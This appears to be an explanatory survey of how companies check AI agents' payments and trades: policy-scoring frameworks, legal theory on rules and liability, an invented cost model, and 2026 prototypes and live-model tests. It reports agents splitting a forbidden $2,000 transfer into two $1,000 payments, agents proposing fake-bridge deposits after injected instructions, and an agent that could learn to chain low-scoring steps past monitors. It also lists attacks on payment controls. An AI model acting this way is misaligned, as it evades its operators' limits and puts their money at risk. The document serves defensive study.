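A is the agent's identity and whatever the organisation has registered about it, such as its purpose and owner. P is the path so far, meaning the steps the agent has taken on its current task, with their inputs and outputs. The proposed next action is s\*. Σ is a record that all the organisation's agents share. The result is the probability that carrying out s\* would break the policy.

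The rules in the running example draw on different inputs.

| Rule | What the check has to know |
|---|---|
| This agent may use the payment tool | The agent's identity and the type of action |
| At most €5,000 per payment | The proposed amount |
| At most €20,000 per day | The proposed amount and the day's total |
| A person approves payments above €2,000 | The proposed amount and whether the path contains an approval |
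| Someone phones the supplier before a payment to a changed account | The proposed account, the supplier file and whether the path contains the call |

The day's total belongs in the shared record rather than the path, because if the agent treats each invoice as a separate task, each path contains only one payment.

A prompt only makes a bad payment less likely. It doesn't evaluate anything, so it doesn't count as a policy in this scheme. Access control, the usual system of permissions for users and programs, is a policy, but a poor one. It gives 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list of permitted actions and 1 if it is not. An agent with permission to pay can therefore pay €5 or €5 million, regardless of how many payments it has already made.

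Kaptein and colleagues define access control narrowly here, and they concede that their description fits most implementations, not all. Many banks attach amounts to a user's permissions, and cards had daily limits before language models existed. For spending limits, the framework is therefore mainly a name for established practice. It adds more when a breach combines several individually harmless steps, such as reading confidential data and then emailing an outsider.

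They require the function to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same result and an auditor can reproduce a decision from the record. A second language model that judges the first would not qualify. They treat its opinion as one more step on the path, and a deterministic policy can take that opinion into account.

When several policies apply to one action, the framework combines their results into the probability of breaking at least one of them:

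v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Ten policies that each give 5% produce a combined figure of about 40%, which might block a payment that no single policy would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues warn about this effect. The formula also assumes that the policies fail independently. If all ten react to the same new account number, the formula counts one doubt ten times, and 40% is too high. Yes-or-no monitors do not have this problem, because a payment is blocked only if at least one of them refuses it.

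After computing v, the system allows the action, blocks it, or does something in between, such as asking a person. The organisation sets the thresholds to get as much useful work from its agents as possible while keeping the expected number of violations below a risk budget, B. Blocking every task would prevent all violations, but no useful work would get done. With B = 0.1, the organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 tasks in breach at any moment. If 50 payment tasks are running and each has a 0.5% chance of a breach, the expected number is 0.25, which is over the budget, so the system has to intervene in some of them.

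The budget counts only the score at the last step of each task. If the agent makes an improper payment at step five and ends by sending a harmless status message, the policies have to carry the earlier breach forward into the final score, or the budget will not count it. There is also no evidence yet that the scores are probabilities. One policy that Kaptein and colleagues propose scores an outgoing message by dividing the sensitivity of the data the agent has read by the highest level on the scale. This measures how serious a leak would be but gives little indication of how likely it is. They acknowledge that the software they describe treats scores as indications of severity. The software comes from Kyvvu, a company where two of them work. Calibrating the scores as probabilities would require many records of agents' work in which people have marked the actual violations. Their paper is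 conceptual and reports no experiments.

### What software can enforce, and what it has to take on trust

Schneider's theorem assumes that the monitor detects the relevant events, but a payment service does not detect goods arriving at a warehouse. Gong and colleagues classify the objects of financial control by how far software can reach them. They write about smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and control assets there, but the classification applies equally well to a bank's payment service.

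Encodable objects are those that the contract can enforce directly, such as a register of mandates, a requirement that three of five named people sign, a waiting period before an increased limit takes effect, and the release of funds once a stated condition is met. The contract proves that the required keys signed, but not that the decision was prudent.

Others are only attestable. The contract can verify who signed a statement, when they signed it, and that nobody has altered it since, but it cannot verify that the statement is true, because that depends on facts outside the system. Gong and colleagues give as examples whether a service was delivered, whether a document is true and whether a counterparty is independent. In the running example, the warehouse's record that the goods arrived and a bank's confirmation that the new account belongs to the supplier are both attestations.

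The remaining objects require human judgement. Software can record that judgement or send the matter to the right person, but it cannot settle the matter itself. Examples are whether €5,000 is a defensible limit, whether the approver understood what she was approving, who is legally responsible for the payment, and who corrects an instruction that was valid but wrong. Adding more contracts does not remove these questions, because somebody holds the key that can change the contracts.

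Reversing the delivery rule helped the company because payment now depends on attestation. The payment service enforces "pay only when someone with the warehouse's key has signed for the goods" rather than "pay only for delivered goods". Fraud is harder because it now requires a false signature as well as a forged invoice, provided that the agent does not hold the warehouse's key and cannot create the record from an email that claims the goods have arrived.

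Some duties in finance are hard to enforce at the moment of transaction, for a reason closer to Schneider's. A broker that owes its client best execution has to get the best reasonably available terms, so a reviewer must compare the trade with others the broker could have made. Market abuse often shows up only in a pattern across many trades. Gong and colleagues describe such obligations as statistical, comparative or visible only afterwards, and deliberately leave them to independent monitoring.

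### Making violations impossible, or answering them

A rule can be enforced without preventing violations in advance. In *On the Characterisation of Law and Computer Systems*, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot (1993) distinguished two ways of making a computer system respect a norm. Designers can make the norm impossible to violate, which Jones and Sergot called regimentation, or they can leave violation possible and specify the consequences, such as a fine, a repair or the loss of a privilege. A hard limit regiments a rule, while an audit also needs rules for what happens after it finds a breach.

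Regimentation also prevents justified violations. An employee can exceed her spending limit to keep a factory running and explain why the next day, but not if software blocks the payment. Punishment, however, works largely by deterrence, and a fine does not deter an AI agent. The penalty has to fall on a person or firm that can change how the agent operates, such as the department that configured it or the vendor that sold it.

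Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, asked when society should control a risk by regulating conduct beforehand and when by making people pay for the harm they cause. One reason to prefer liability is that the people who run an activity often know its risks and benefits better than a regulator does. Liability also costs little to administer when harm is rare, because there are no claims to handle until someone is hurt. The case for regulation is stronger when the person responsible may be unable to pay for the whole loss or may never be sued.

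Inside a company, the accounts department usually knows more about an invoice than the risk department that sets the limits, which is a reason to give accounts discretion and check its work later. But if an invoice is forged, the forger will probably be untraceable, and the vendor's contract may cap the vendor's liability well below the loss. The case for checking in advance is therefore stronger when the payment is larger or harder to recover. Shavell did not think either approach was generally better, and argued that society often does best to use them together.

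*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) examines the related choice of when to decide what the law requires. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles this in advance, while a standard, such as a duty not to drive at an excessive speed, leaves it to whoever later judges the case. Rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply. If the same situation arises thousands of times, the savings in applying a rule cover the expense of writing it, and people also spend less to find out what it requires of them. A standard is usually cheaper for rare and varied situations.

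Payments to regular suppliers are frequent and similar, so rules suit them. Acquisitions of other companies are rare and differ from one another, so it makes more sense for people to judge them against a standard such as "in the interests of the business". Kaplow also warned against assuming that rules are simple and standards subtle. A payment service can easily apply a separate limit to each supplier and each category of goods, so a company that finds a €5,000 limit too crude can write a more detailed rule instead of giving up on rules.

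### What each control costs

The following cost model is the author's illustration, and all its figures are invented. It compares the average cost per payment of three controls: auditing all payments later, asking a person to approve each one, and using a rule to block some of them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a payment is improper | 0.5% |
| L | Loss from an improper payment | €10,000 |
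| a | Cost of auditing one payment | €1 |
| d | Share of improper payments the audit detects | 0.8 |
| r | Share of the loss recovered after detection | 0.5 |
| c | Cost of asking a person about one payment | €6 |
| q | Share of improper payments the reviewer catches | 0.7 |
| f | Share of proper payments the rule blocks | 2% |
| V | Cost of one false block | €300 |
| h | Share of improper payments the rule catches | 0.9 |

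Without any control, the company loses an average of pL per payment, which is €50 here. An audit recovers a fraction dr of that loss, here 40%. A reviewer prevents a fraction q of it. A blocking rule prevents a fraction h, but it also blocks some proper payments, at a cost of V each. In the second results column below, the false-block rate is raised to 10%. In the last column, it stays at 10%, while L is reduced to €100 and V to €30.

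| Control | Average cost per payment | Base case | f = 10% | f = 10%, small payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | a + pL(1 − dr) | €31.0 | €31.0 | €1.3 |
| Asking | c + pL(1 − q) | €21.0 | €21.0 | €6.2 |
| Blocking | (1 − p)fV + pL(1 − h) | €11.0 | €34.9 | €3.0 |

Blocking is cheapest in the base case because the rule catches most improper payments and rarely stops a proper one. Blocking and asking for approval cost the same when the false-block rate f is about 5.4%. At 10%, blocking is the most expensive control and asking is the cheapest. For small payments, auditing is cheapest because a reviewer's attention costs €6, far more than the 50 cents the company would lose on average.

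The company would therefore need to estimate f before switching a rule on. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy in a mode that only logs what it would have done. The company can then review the payments the policy would have refused and learn how many were proper, without delaying any.

In the model, if blocking is not an option and the loss from an improper payment is its full amount, asking for approval is better than auditing only above about €3,300. On these figures, the €2,000 approval threshold is too low. If the company can never recover the money, as with many blockchain transfers, r falls to zero and the break-even point drops to about €1,400. The right threshold therefore depends on how reversible the payment is.

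Companies can also combine the controls, for example by having a person review only the payments that the rule flags. At f = 10% this costs about €19 per payment, less than any single control, because the reviewer sees only about one payment in ten. At f = 2% it costs slightly under €19 and is worse than blocking outright, because the reviewer wrongly releases 30% of the improper payments that the rule flagged. In the base case, adding an audit to the blocking rule costs €1 and saves €2. These figures depend on the reviewer and the audit doing as well on the payments that reach them as on payments in general.

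The formulas leave out the cost of building the control. In the base case, blocking saves €10 per payment compared with asking, so a rule that costs €50,000 to install pays for itself after about 5,000 payments. This illustrates Kaplow's point about frequency. The formula for asking also omits the delay to every payment and the proper payments that a reviewer rejects.

Average costs also don't show whether a single loss could be catastrophic. A 1-in-200 chance of losing €10,000 and a 1-in-200,000 chance of losing €10 million both average €50 per payment, but only the second might bankrupt the company. An agent's errors can be correlated. If it misreads one invoice, it may misread every invoice with the same layout, and an agent stuck in a loop can repeat a payment hundreds of times before anyone notices. A daily limit of €20,000 caps the damage on every route it covers, whatever the value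 of p, but a comparison of average costs leaves out this benefit.

Fatigue affects q, but the model holds it at 0.7 however many payments the reviewer sees. A person who has approved 150 in a row may hardly look at the next one. If q falls below 0.5 in the base case, asking for approval costs more than auditing afterwards. Experiments are needed to measure how well people review such requests.

The model also holds p, d and h fixed, although fraudsters adapt. A rule that caught 90% of last year's forged invoices will catch a smaller share once senders learn to keep each invoice below the threshold. Agents could adapt too. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not study the checks and plan around them, but call this assumption fragile. An agent with a long-term memory and access to its own scores could learn to choose steps that each score low but together achieve what the policy forbids.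 The researchers suggest simulating how the agent would continue and scoring the result before allowing its next step, but they leave open whether this can be done reliably without putting another unpredictable model inside the check.

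## Prototypes that check a transaction before it executes

Schneider's theorem assumes that the action a monitor approves is the one that happens. This assumption can fail for payments. An agent might change the account number after the check, submit an approved payment twice, or hold a key that lets it pay without any check. On a blockchain, the same instruction can also have a different result a few seconds later. In 2026 researchers published several prototypes that address these problems and tested some of them with scripted attacks.

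### A token for one exact payment

In Gong and colleagues' Authority–Inference Separation design, the agent holds no credential that can move money. It can only submit a structured proposal that specifies the payment details, the payment channel and the agent's mandate. Software then computes a hash of the proposal, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a field.

A separate control service, which uses no language model, checks the proposal against the mandate, the current policy version, the day's total and any human approval. It either refuses the proposal or issues a token, which is a signed message containing the fingerprint, the agent's identity, the policy version, the payment channel, an expiry time and a single-use number. Each decision includes a reason code. The service also records the agent's own explanation, which may help with later diagnosis but doesn't affect the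 decision.

The component that holds the bank credential checks the token again just before paying. It pays only if the token's signature is genuine, the fingerprint matches the payment, the token has not expired, and nobody has used its number before. It marks the number as used in the same operation. Wu (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, proposes a similar division for risky AI actions in general, in which one object records the decision and software validates a separate grant again when it is used.

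Gong and colleagues wrote 48 test cases, 12 for each of four areas of finance: treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. Thirty-six were attacks, eight were valid transactions, and four were payments for a service that never arrived. They ran every case on three systems. In the first, the agent had direct access to the payment component. In the second, the software that coordinates the agent checked each proposal, but nothing tied that check to the payment that followed. The third was the full design.

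| Type of attack | Cases | Accepted with direct access | Accepted with checks in the coordinating software | Accepted by the full design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive amount, disallowed asset, expired mandate, missing approval | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Outdated policy, injected instruction, changed recipient, changed payment channel, reused authorisation | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| All attacks | 36 | 36 | 20 | 0 |

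All three systems accepted the eight valid cases. The full design kept the record open in the four non-delivery cases, while the other two marked those transactions as complete.

The zero follows largely from how Gong and colleagues built the systems. The second system had no one-time numbers, so it was bound to accept a reused authorisation, while the full design would reject one unless its code had a bug. Gong and colleagues say they expected rates of exactly zero or one. The 36 attacks were nine attacks repeated in four settings, and no language model took part. The test therefore confirms that the mechanism works as designed against these attacks, but does not estimate how often a real agent would attempt a bad payment. Eight valid cases are also too few to estimate the rate of false blocks reliably. Even if they were a random sample, a system that wrongly refused 30% of valid payments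 would have about a 6% chance of approving all eight.

One-time tokens can fail to prevent duplicate payments when an agent retries a request. Suppose a manager approves the €4,800 payment, the connection drops, and the agent asks again. If the service issues a second token with a new number, both tokens are valid and the company may pay twice. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by keeping one lasting record for each human confirmation. A retry retrieves the existing record instead of creating another authorisation, even if the agent has started a new session.

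*Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that a trading system may reserve part of a risk budget for an order and later treat that reservation as permission to send the order, although nobody has checked the latest price. The paper's system, SAGE-Fin, gives each permission a type, and the component that sends orders accepts only the type issued for execution. It rechecks the permission if the account or the market has changed.

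Tang and colleagues' prototype made the same accept-or-refuse decision as their reference specification in all 616 cases they wrote. They present this as evidence that the code follows the specification, not that the specification is safe. A digital-asset platform has since used the part of the prototype that checks replies to customers, and an operational team independent of the developers reviewed that part favourably. The platform has not allowed Tang and colleagues to publish figures from the review.

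### A wallet that limits the agent's key

A company can also build the limits into the account. Whoever holds the private key to an ordinary blockchain account controls everything in it, which Gong considers a poor fit for autonomous agents. In a smart-contract wallet, a program on the blockchain controls the money and restricts what each key can do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes a standard for such wallets called ERC-4337. The agent sends a signed request to a shared contract, which runs the wallet's own validation code before the transaction executes.

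The owner keeps the main key and gives the agent a session key, which works only for certain transactions and for a limited time. Suppose the company in the running example holds digital tokens worth one euro each. It gives its agent a 30-day session key that can transfer these tokens to listed suppliers' addresses, up to €5,000 at a time and €20,000 per day.

The agent uses this key to sign a transfer of €4,800. The wallet checks that it recognises the key and that the 30 days have not passed. It also checks that the recipient's address is on the list, that the amount is within the €5,000 limit, and that adding it to the day's total keeps that total within €20,000. If every check passes, the wallet moves the money and updates the total in the same transaction; otherwise, no money moves. The wallet could also require a manager's signature for transfers above €2,000.

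If the invoice gives a new address, the wallet refuses the transfer until the owner adds the address with the main key. This check does not help if the owner also believes a forged invoice.

Someone who steals the session key can still spend up to its limits. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the maximum loss as the limit per period multiplied by the number of periods in which the key is valid. Here that is €20,000 × 30, or €600,000, if the wallet holds that much. If the key starts at noon and the daily total resets at midnight, its 30 days touch 31 calendar days and the maximum rises to €620,000. Without an expiry date, the formula gives no maximum. A manager who approves a limit of "€20,000 per day" may not realise that this puts €600,000 at risk. The recipient list makes such a theft harder, because the thief must also control a listed address.

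These figures assume that the session key can only make transfers. Token contracts usually also have a function that gives a chosen address a standing right to withdraw tokens later. Calling it moves no money at first, so a limit on transfers may not cover it. You et al. point out that a rule fixing the recipient works only if the key can call only the transfer function. Otherwise the key can give the permitted recipient a withdrawal right, which the recipient can use to send the tokens anywhere.

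In one example, a shopper authorises a coffee merchant to receive $25 by Friday. The wallet signs a withdrawal right showing the correct merchant, amount and deadline. But the deadline limits only when someone can register the right, not when they can use it, so a thief who steals the merchant's key a month later can still take the $25.

Closure, a checker written by You et al., works out every transfer a signed object could allow and compares the result with the mandate. They tested it on 2,130 generated objects, of which 1,680 allowed at least one transfer that the mandate prohibited. Closure rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450. A simulation of the intended payment accepted half of the 1,680, and 265 of them passed both a check of the displayed fields and a check against a list of allowed addresses. Because they had written both the checker and the attack programs, they also used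 a separate tool that generated its own sequences of operations.

Some signed payments fix the recipient and the amount but not the purpose. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a shop's payment protocol may name an order, but the token contract enforces only the fields that the wallet signed. The researchers found that putting the order's terms into the signed one-time number ties the payment to that order. Gong and colleagues do something similar with their fingerprint.

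According to Gong, limits placed in a contract can be rigid, expensive and too public for institutions. A competitor might be able to read a company's list of suppliers, for example. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) instead puts the checks in the software module that holds the key. The module runs eight checks in a fixed order, including ones on the payment amount, the time of day, the recipient and the daily, weekly and monthly budgets. A payment that fails any check goes to a person for review.

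Wang's module reserves the amount as part of the budget check. It keeps the reservation after a signed payment leaves the module, because the agent could still submit that payment later. The module's rules stay private and cost no blockchain fees, but, as Wang acknowledges, they bind the agent only if it has no other way to reach the signing functions. A smart-contract wallet would still apply its limits to an agent that escaped its software environment with the session key.

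### When the facts change after the check

A transfer of €4,800 in an ordinary token moves €4,800 whenever it executes, but the result of a trade can change between approval and execution. Suppose an agent uses dollar tokens to buy ether, Ethereum's currency, from a pool whose price depends on how much of each the pool holds. Another trader may see the pending purchase and buy first, which worsens the agent's price. A transaction's result can also change if a contract's operator replaces its code or a token's issuer raises its transfer fee. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) presents a prototype designed to keep such changes, known as state drift, from making an approved transaction harmful.

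The prototype puts a guard between the agent and the signing key. The guard first runs the proposed transaction on a local copy of the blockchain and records its effects, including changes in the wallet's balances, the amounts received by approved payees, any withdrawal rights that remain afterward and any change in who owns a contract. It immediately rejects any transaction that breaks a fixed rule, such as the ban on sending money to an unlisted personal account.

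The guard then compares the loss with what the policy allows. In the tests, a trade could lose up to 3% of the value sent out plus $25, and losses in one session could not exceed $5,000. Approved payments do not count as losses. Because the exact prices are uncertain, the guard must prove that the trade complies at every price within 0.5% of the quoted one. It uses a solver, a program that searches for a combination of prices that would break the policy and can prove that none exists. Ghosh acknowledges that a simpler worst-case calculation would also work for this policy, but expects the solver to be useful for more complicated ones.

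Next, the guard sets conditions for the real execution. The wallet must not lose more of any asset than it did in the simulation, and it must receive at least 99% of what it received there. The solver has to prove that every result within these conditions complies with the policy:

for all prices p in the range and all Δ ≥ c: L(Δ, p) ≤ s·V(c, p) + f

Here Δ stands for the actual changes in the wallet's balances and c for the lowest changes the conditions permit. L is the loss, V is the value sent out, s is 3% and f is $25. A second inequality keeps the session's total loss within its budget.

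Suppose the agent sends $10,000 and receives ether worth $9,970 in the simulation. The conditions require at least 99% of that ether, worth about $9,870 at the quoted price. If the wallet receives only this minimum, and the dollar token is really worth 0.5% more than quoted and ether 0.5% less, the loss is about $229. The policy allows a loss of about $326, so the guard signs. If another trader then moves the price so that the wallet would receive only $9,500 worth of ether, the wallet cancels the whole exchange.

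Ghosh's theorem states that if the solver has proved both inequalities and the transaction completes, the actual result complies with the value policy, whatever happened on the blockchain in the meantime. This holds because the wallet measures its balances, runs the trade and measures them again within a single transaction, during which no other transaction can take effect. The transaction is also atomic, meaning that either all of its steps take effect or none do.

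The theorem holds only if the true prices lie in the assumed range, the token contracts report balances honestly, and the agent does not have the signing key. It does not cover assets that the guard does not track, or signatures given outside a transaction, such as the one granting the withdrawal right in the coffee example.

### How well the guard performed

Ghosh tested the guard on 260 scripted scenarios, made up of ten versions each of 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of legitimate activity. He counted a scenario as harmful if, without any defence, money reached accounts the attacker controlled or was destroyed, or the attacker gained ownership of a vault.

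| Control | Harmful scenarios prevented | Legitimate scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed contracts and recipients | 100 of 140 (71.4%) | 100 of 120 (83.3%) |
| Simulation and policy check before signing | 81 of 140 (57.9%) | 117 of 120 (97.5%) |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 of 140 (93.6%) | 117 of 120 (97.5%) |

State drift accounts for the entire difference between the last two rows. Five of the 14 kinds of attack, or 50 scenarios, changed conditions after the check. Simulation missed all 50. With the full system, the wallet cancelled 40 of these transactions, and the other ten went ahead but gained the attacker nothing. Among the other scenarios, simulation and the full system failed in the same nine.

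The percentages therefore depend heavily on how many drift attacks Ghosh included, and with fewer of them simulation would have looked much better. Ghosh did not measure how often real transactions drift, and calls measuring this the most valuable next step. He also reports a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 97% for the guard's prevention rate, but versions of the same attack nearly always had the same outcome, so the 140 scenarios provide much less evidence than 140 independent ones would.

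An independent audit found a serious flaw in the first version of the guard. When the agent paid an approved payee, the guard credited the amount sent, even if the token's issuer took part of it as a fee, so the calculation missed the loss. The solver could not have found this flaw because its proof, though correct, used the amount sent instead of the amount received. Ghosh changed the guard to credit only what the payee received, and made the wallet check that amount at execution. Without this check, all ten attacks that raised the fee after the simulation were successful.

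The nine attacks that still succeeded drained the wallet slowly. The agent traded repeatedly with a pool that gave it a slightly poor price, losing about 1.8% each time, well within the 3% the policy allowed. The policy has to allow some loss because ordinary trades incur fees and move the price. Checking a single trade does not show whether a 1.8% loss is a normal cost or goes to an attacker. Only the session budget stopped the drain. The attacker gained between $4,530 and $4,760 in each of these scenarios, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 in the same kind of attack without a defence. The budget resets each session, so an agent that opens a new session every day could lose up to $150,000 in 30 days.

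A smaller budget would reduce this loss but block more legitimate transactions. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 legitimate transactions each, and 183 of the 200 went through. The guard blocked nine because ordinary costs had used up the session's budget, and four because they were large trades. The remaining four would have failed even without the guard. In another run, where pool prices moved away from the guard's fixed prices, only 155 went through. The 97.5% in the table comes from scenarios that each started with a fresh budget, so it probably overstates how smoothly the system would run over a working day.

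The guard usually needed less than a fifth of a second per decision. The extra blockchain computation would cost about a dollar per transaction at the middle of the three fee levels Ghosh considers, which is small for a $10,000 trade but far too much for a ten-cent payment.

### A language model as reviewer

Ghosh also had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 review transactions from 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. The model read the task and the proposed transaction, then decided whether to allow the transaction. It prevented 58.3% of the attacks, compared with 93.3% for Proof-Gated Signing on the same scenarios. Giving the model the simulated effects as well did not change the share of attacks it prevented, but it raised the share of legitimate scenarios it let through from 85% to 98%.

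The results for individual attacks changed a lot even though the total did not. With the simulation, the model stopped all five attacks that used a fake pool, up from one. However, it approved all five in which the operator later replaced a pool's code, up from two. The simulation showed a normal trade because it ran before the replacement. Ghosh concludes that such evidence can make a reviewer more confident about the wrong situation. The test covered only one model and five cases of each attack, so the result is only suggestive. But the explanation is plausible and would also apply to a human approver who sees the same preview.

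The model refused all five trades in which the agent had set no minimum price, before anyone had exploited them. It also refused all five harmless trades with the same feature, though it allowed four of them once it was given the simulation. But it approved every deposit into a fake bridge, a contract that supposedly moved money to another blockchain. These deposits looked exactly like real ones, but the guard refused them because the wallet received nothing in return. The guard would refuse a deposit into a genuine bridge for the same reason, unless the owner had approved that bridge in advance.

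In another 20 episodes, two language models operated the wallet themselves, and they encountered malicious instructions in 12 of them. The models ignored many of these instructions, but both proposed the deposit into the fake bridge, and the guard blocked it.

### Translating written policy into formal rules

Ghosh's policy consists of a few numbers, whereas a bank's policies may fill hundreds of pages. In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie (2026) proposes that compliance officers write rules in English and that Aristotle, an AI theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic AI, translate them into Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The software would block each action an agent proposed unless Lean verified a proof that the action complied with the rules.

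One of Rashie's examples is a rule against trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Suppose the firm starts the day with €1 million and has €400,000 left when its agent proposes an €80,000 trade. That is 8% of the opening capital but 20% of what remains, so whether the system allows the trade depends on which figure the translated rule uses. Lean accepts either translation as valid code because it only checks whether a conclusion follows from the rules. It doesn't check whether the rules match what the compliance officer meant, so the system would apply a mistranslated rule to every trade.

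Rashie says the translation is the system's main weakness and warns that an attacker could also manipulate it. He suggests a fixed table that links financial terms to symbols in the code. Like Kaptein and colleagues, he suggests a log-only trial, in which the firm compares the system's verdicts with those of human reviewers. That trial would be essential, since Rashie gives no accuracy figure for translated financial policies. His figure of five microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for access permissions, not from a trading system.

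Some of the proposal's claims are greatly overstated. Rashie writes that a firm using the finished system would be "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations". He also argues that running the software in a sandbox, an isolated environment, would contain the damage if an attacker got past the translation. But a wrongly approved trade must leave the sandbox to reach the exchange, so the sandbox cannot prevent the loss.

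Tang and colleagues are more cautious about rules that come out of a conversation. In their example, a manager asks a system to relax its checks on losses for institutional accounts after hours. The manager does not say over what period to measure losses, how to verify that an account is institutional, or how to undo the change. In SAGE-Fin, a conversation can produce a proposed rule, but the rule takes effect only after separate validation and authorisation.

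### Keys, rule changes, revocation and outages

All these designs need someone to keep the powerful keys away from the agent. Ghosh's guard offers no protection if the agent has the signing key and can call the wallet's unguarded function. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a design that keeps the key in a hardware device, behind software that checks each signing request. A human operator registers the permitted tools and the types of input they accept, and each session has a maximum number of signatures. The agent cannot supply its own list of permissions. A company that adopts such a system still has to decide who may configure the device and who can replace it if it fails.

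Who can change a limit matters as much as the limit itself. In Wang's system, the module applies a change only if the owner has signed it. Raising a budget, widening the agent's powers or deleting the whole recipient list also requires a fingerprint or face scan, while adding one recipient requires only an ordinary confirmation. For a company that pays invoices, this order of strictness seems wrong, because a forger needs to get only one new account number onto the list. Wang's system also allows a payment if any of the agent's active policies permits it. If the owner forgets to withdraw an old emergency policy with a €50,000 limit, a new €5,000 limit has no effect on payments that the old policy covers.

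Gong and colleagues suggest requiring more signatures for a large increase, and a waiting period so that others in the company can object. They also warn that whoever holds the contract's upgrade key may have more power than a manager with ordinary spending authority, because they can replace the rules.

If the owner discovers that someone has taken over the agent, she can revoke its authority. In Wang's system this stops new signatures, but it does not affect payments the module has already signed and released, money already in escrow, or withdrawal rights already granted. The owner has to cancel those separately, where the payment system allows it. With tokens like those of Gong and colleagues, the company must also decide what happens to unused tokens it has already issued, and how quickly the revocation must reach the payment component. Short expiry times help with both problems.

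Finally, the company needs the manual route that Gong and colleagues recommend for outages. They did not test this route, revocation or the theft of keys. A mistake in a manual payment could undo the limits. If a clerk pays €15,000 by hand during an outage and nobody adds it to the day's total, the service will restart and let the agent pay another €20,000.

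## Tests with language models: rules in the prompt against rules at the tool

The scripted tests of prototypes don't show how often a language model would propose a forbidden action on its own, or what it would do after a refusal. In 2026 several groups of researchers ran live models to find out. Most of their tasks involve flight bookings, emails and shared files, and only a few involve payments. But the problem is the same as for the invoice agent, because the model has been told the rule but the tool will still carry out a forbidden action if the model requests it.

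### Same tasks, different controls

These tests usually keep the model and tasks fixed and change only how the policy is enforced. An agent works in a simulated company with a database, tools and a written policy. In one condition, the policy appears only in the agent's prompt. In the other, software checks each tool call before it executes. The prompt often contains the policy in the second condition too, so the difference in results shows only what the check adds to the prompt. Some researchers change only the prompt, for example by adding the rules or telling the agent to ask before it acts.

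The violation rate is the share of actions that break a rule, though some researchers count runs with at least one violation instead. Task success is the share of runs that end with the requested work done. Software can often check this by comparing the final database with the correct one. False blocks are harder to count, because somebody has to decide which refused actions were legitimate.

Small differences in these definitions can change a result a lot. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) analysed 14,294 trials in which agents could delete files. The average violation rate was 1.21% when counting only attempts to delete the protected directory or something inside it, 12.9% when also counting attempts to delete a folder that contained that directory, and 20.2% when counting every attempted deletion. Leong had fixed the narrowest definition in advance and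 chose the middle one after seeing the data.

### Compliant words, forbidden transfers

Asking a payment agent what it would do is not enough to test it, as Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) show in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They gave two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, a limit of $1,000 per transfer and an explicit ban on splitting larger sums. Llama never gave an answer that broke the rules when it had no transfer tool, but with the tool and the same prompts it attempted or made forbidden transfers in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on the kind of request. In one example, a model refused to send $2,000 because of the limit when it had no tool, but once it had the tool, it announced two separate transactions and sent $1,000 twice.

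Mistral's written answers broke the rules more often, in up to 18% of runs for some kinds of request, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance for both models. The researchers designed the requests as stress tests and expect fewer violations in routine use, so these rates are weak evidence of how current agents behave.

### How a refusal can help an agent finish its task

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used 50 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays an airline customer and the agent handles the request. The airline's policy forbids some cancellations, but the cancellation tool only checks that the booking exists, so the agent has to apply the rest of the policy itself.

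gpt-4o-mini, an older budget model, completed 29.6% of runs correctly with the policy in its prompt. In 78% of its failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. Reddy and colleagues call these failures silent because an operator reading the log would see a finished job.

They then added four checks, short programs that read the booking database before a change executes. If a check blocks a change, the database stays as it was and the agent receives the reason. The success rate rose to 42.0%. When they repeated the experiment with new random seeds and three times as many runs, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

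Blocking a forbidden cancellation helps an agent succeed on this benchmark, because a task fails when the final database doesn't match the correct one. The booking stays intact, and the agent can then offer something the policy allows or tell the customer that it can't cancel. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. With the checks, agents handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 without them. A firmer prompt would not have helped, because the model was wrong about the facts of the booking, which the check reads from the database.

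The gain came mostly from the 26 tasks in which a check refused something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be chance. The agent did not always recover from a refusal, and in one task it kept running into the same one and failed all five runs.

Reddy and colleagues also checked whether each refusal was correct. They counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's own solution did not make the refused change, and as a false block if it did.

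| What the check examines | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the booking is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Whether the agent has read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Whether a baggage change follows the allowance rules | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Whether the number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 (100%) |

Nearly all the improvement came from the cancellation check, the only one whose removal lowered success. The baggage check was just as deterministic but was wrong 40 times out of 42. A company that looked only at the overall success rate would see an improvement and might not notice that one of its four checks mostly blocked legitimate work.

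The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the refusal. The agent also received an explanation, which may have helped it choose a better action, and the researchers did not test a more forceful prompt. The runs with new seeds repeated the same 50 tasks, so they do not show how well the checks would work on unfamiliar ones. When a check crashed, the software allowed the action, which avoids false blocks in an experiment but is not what a company would want for payments.

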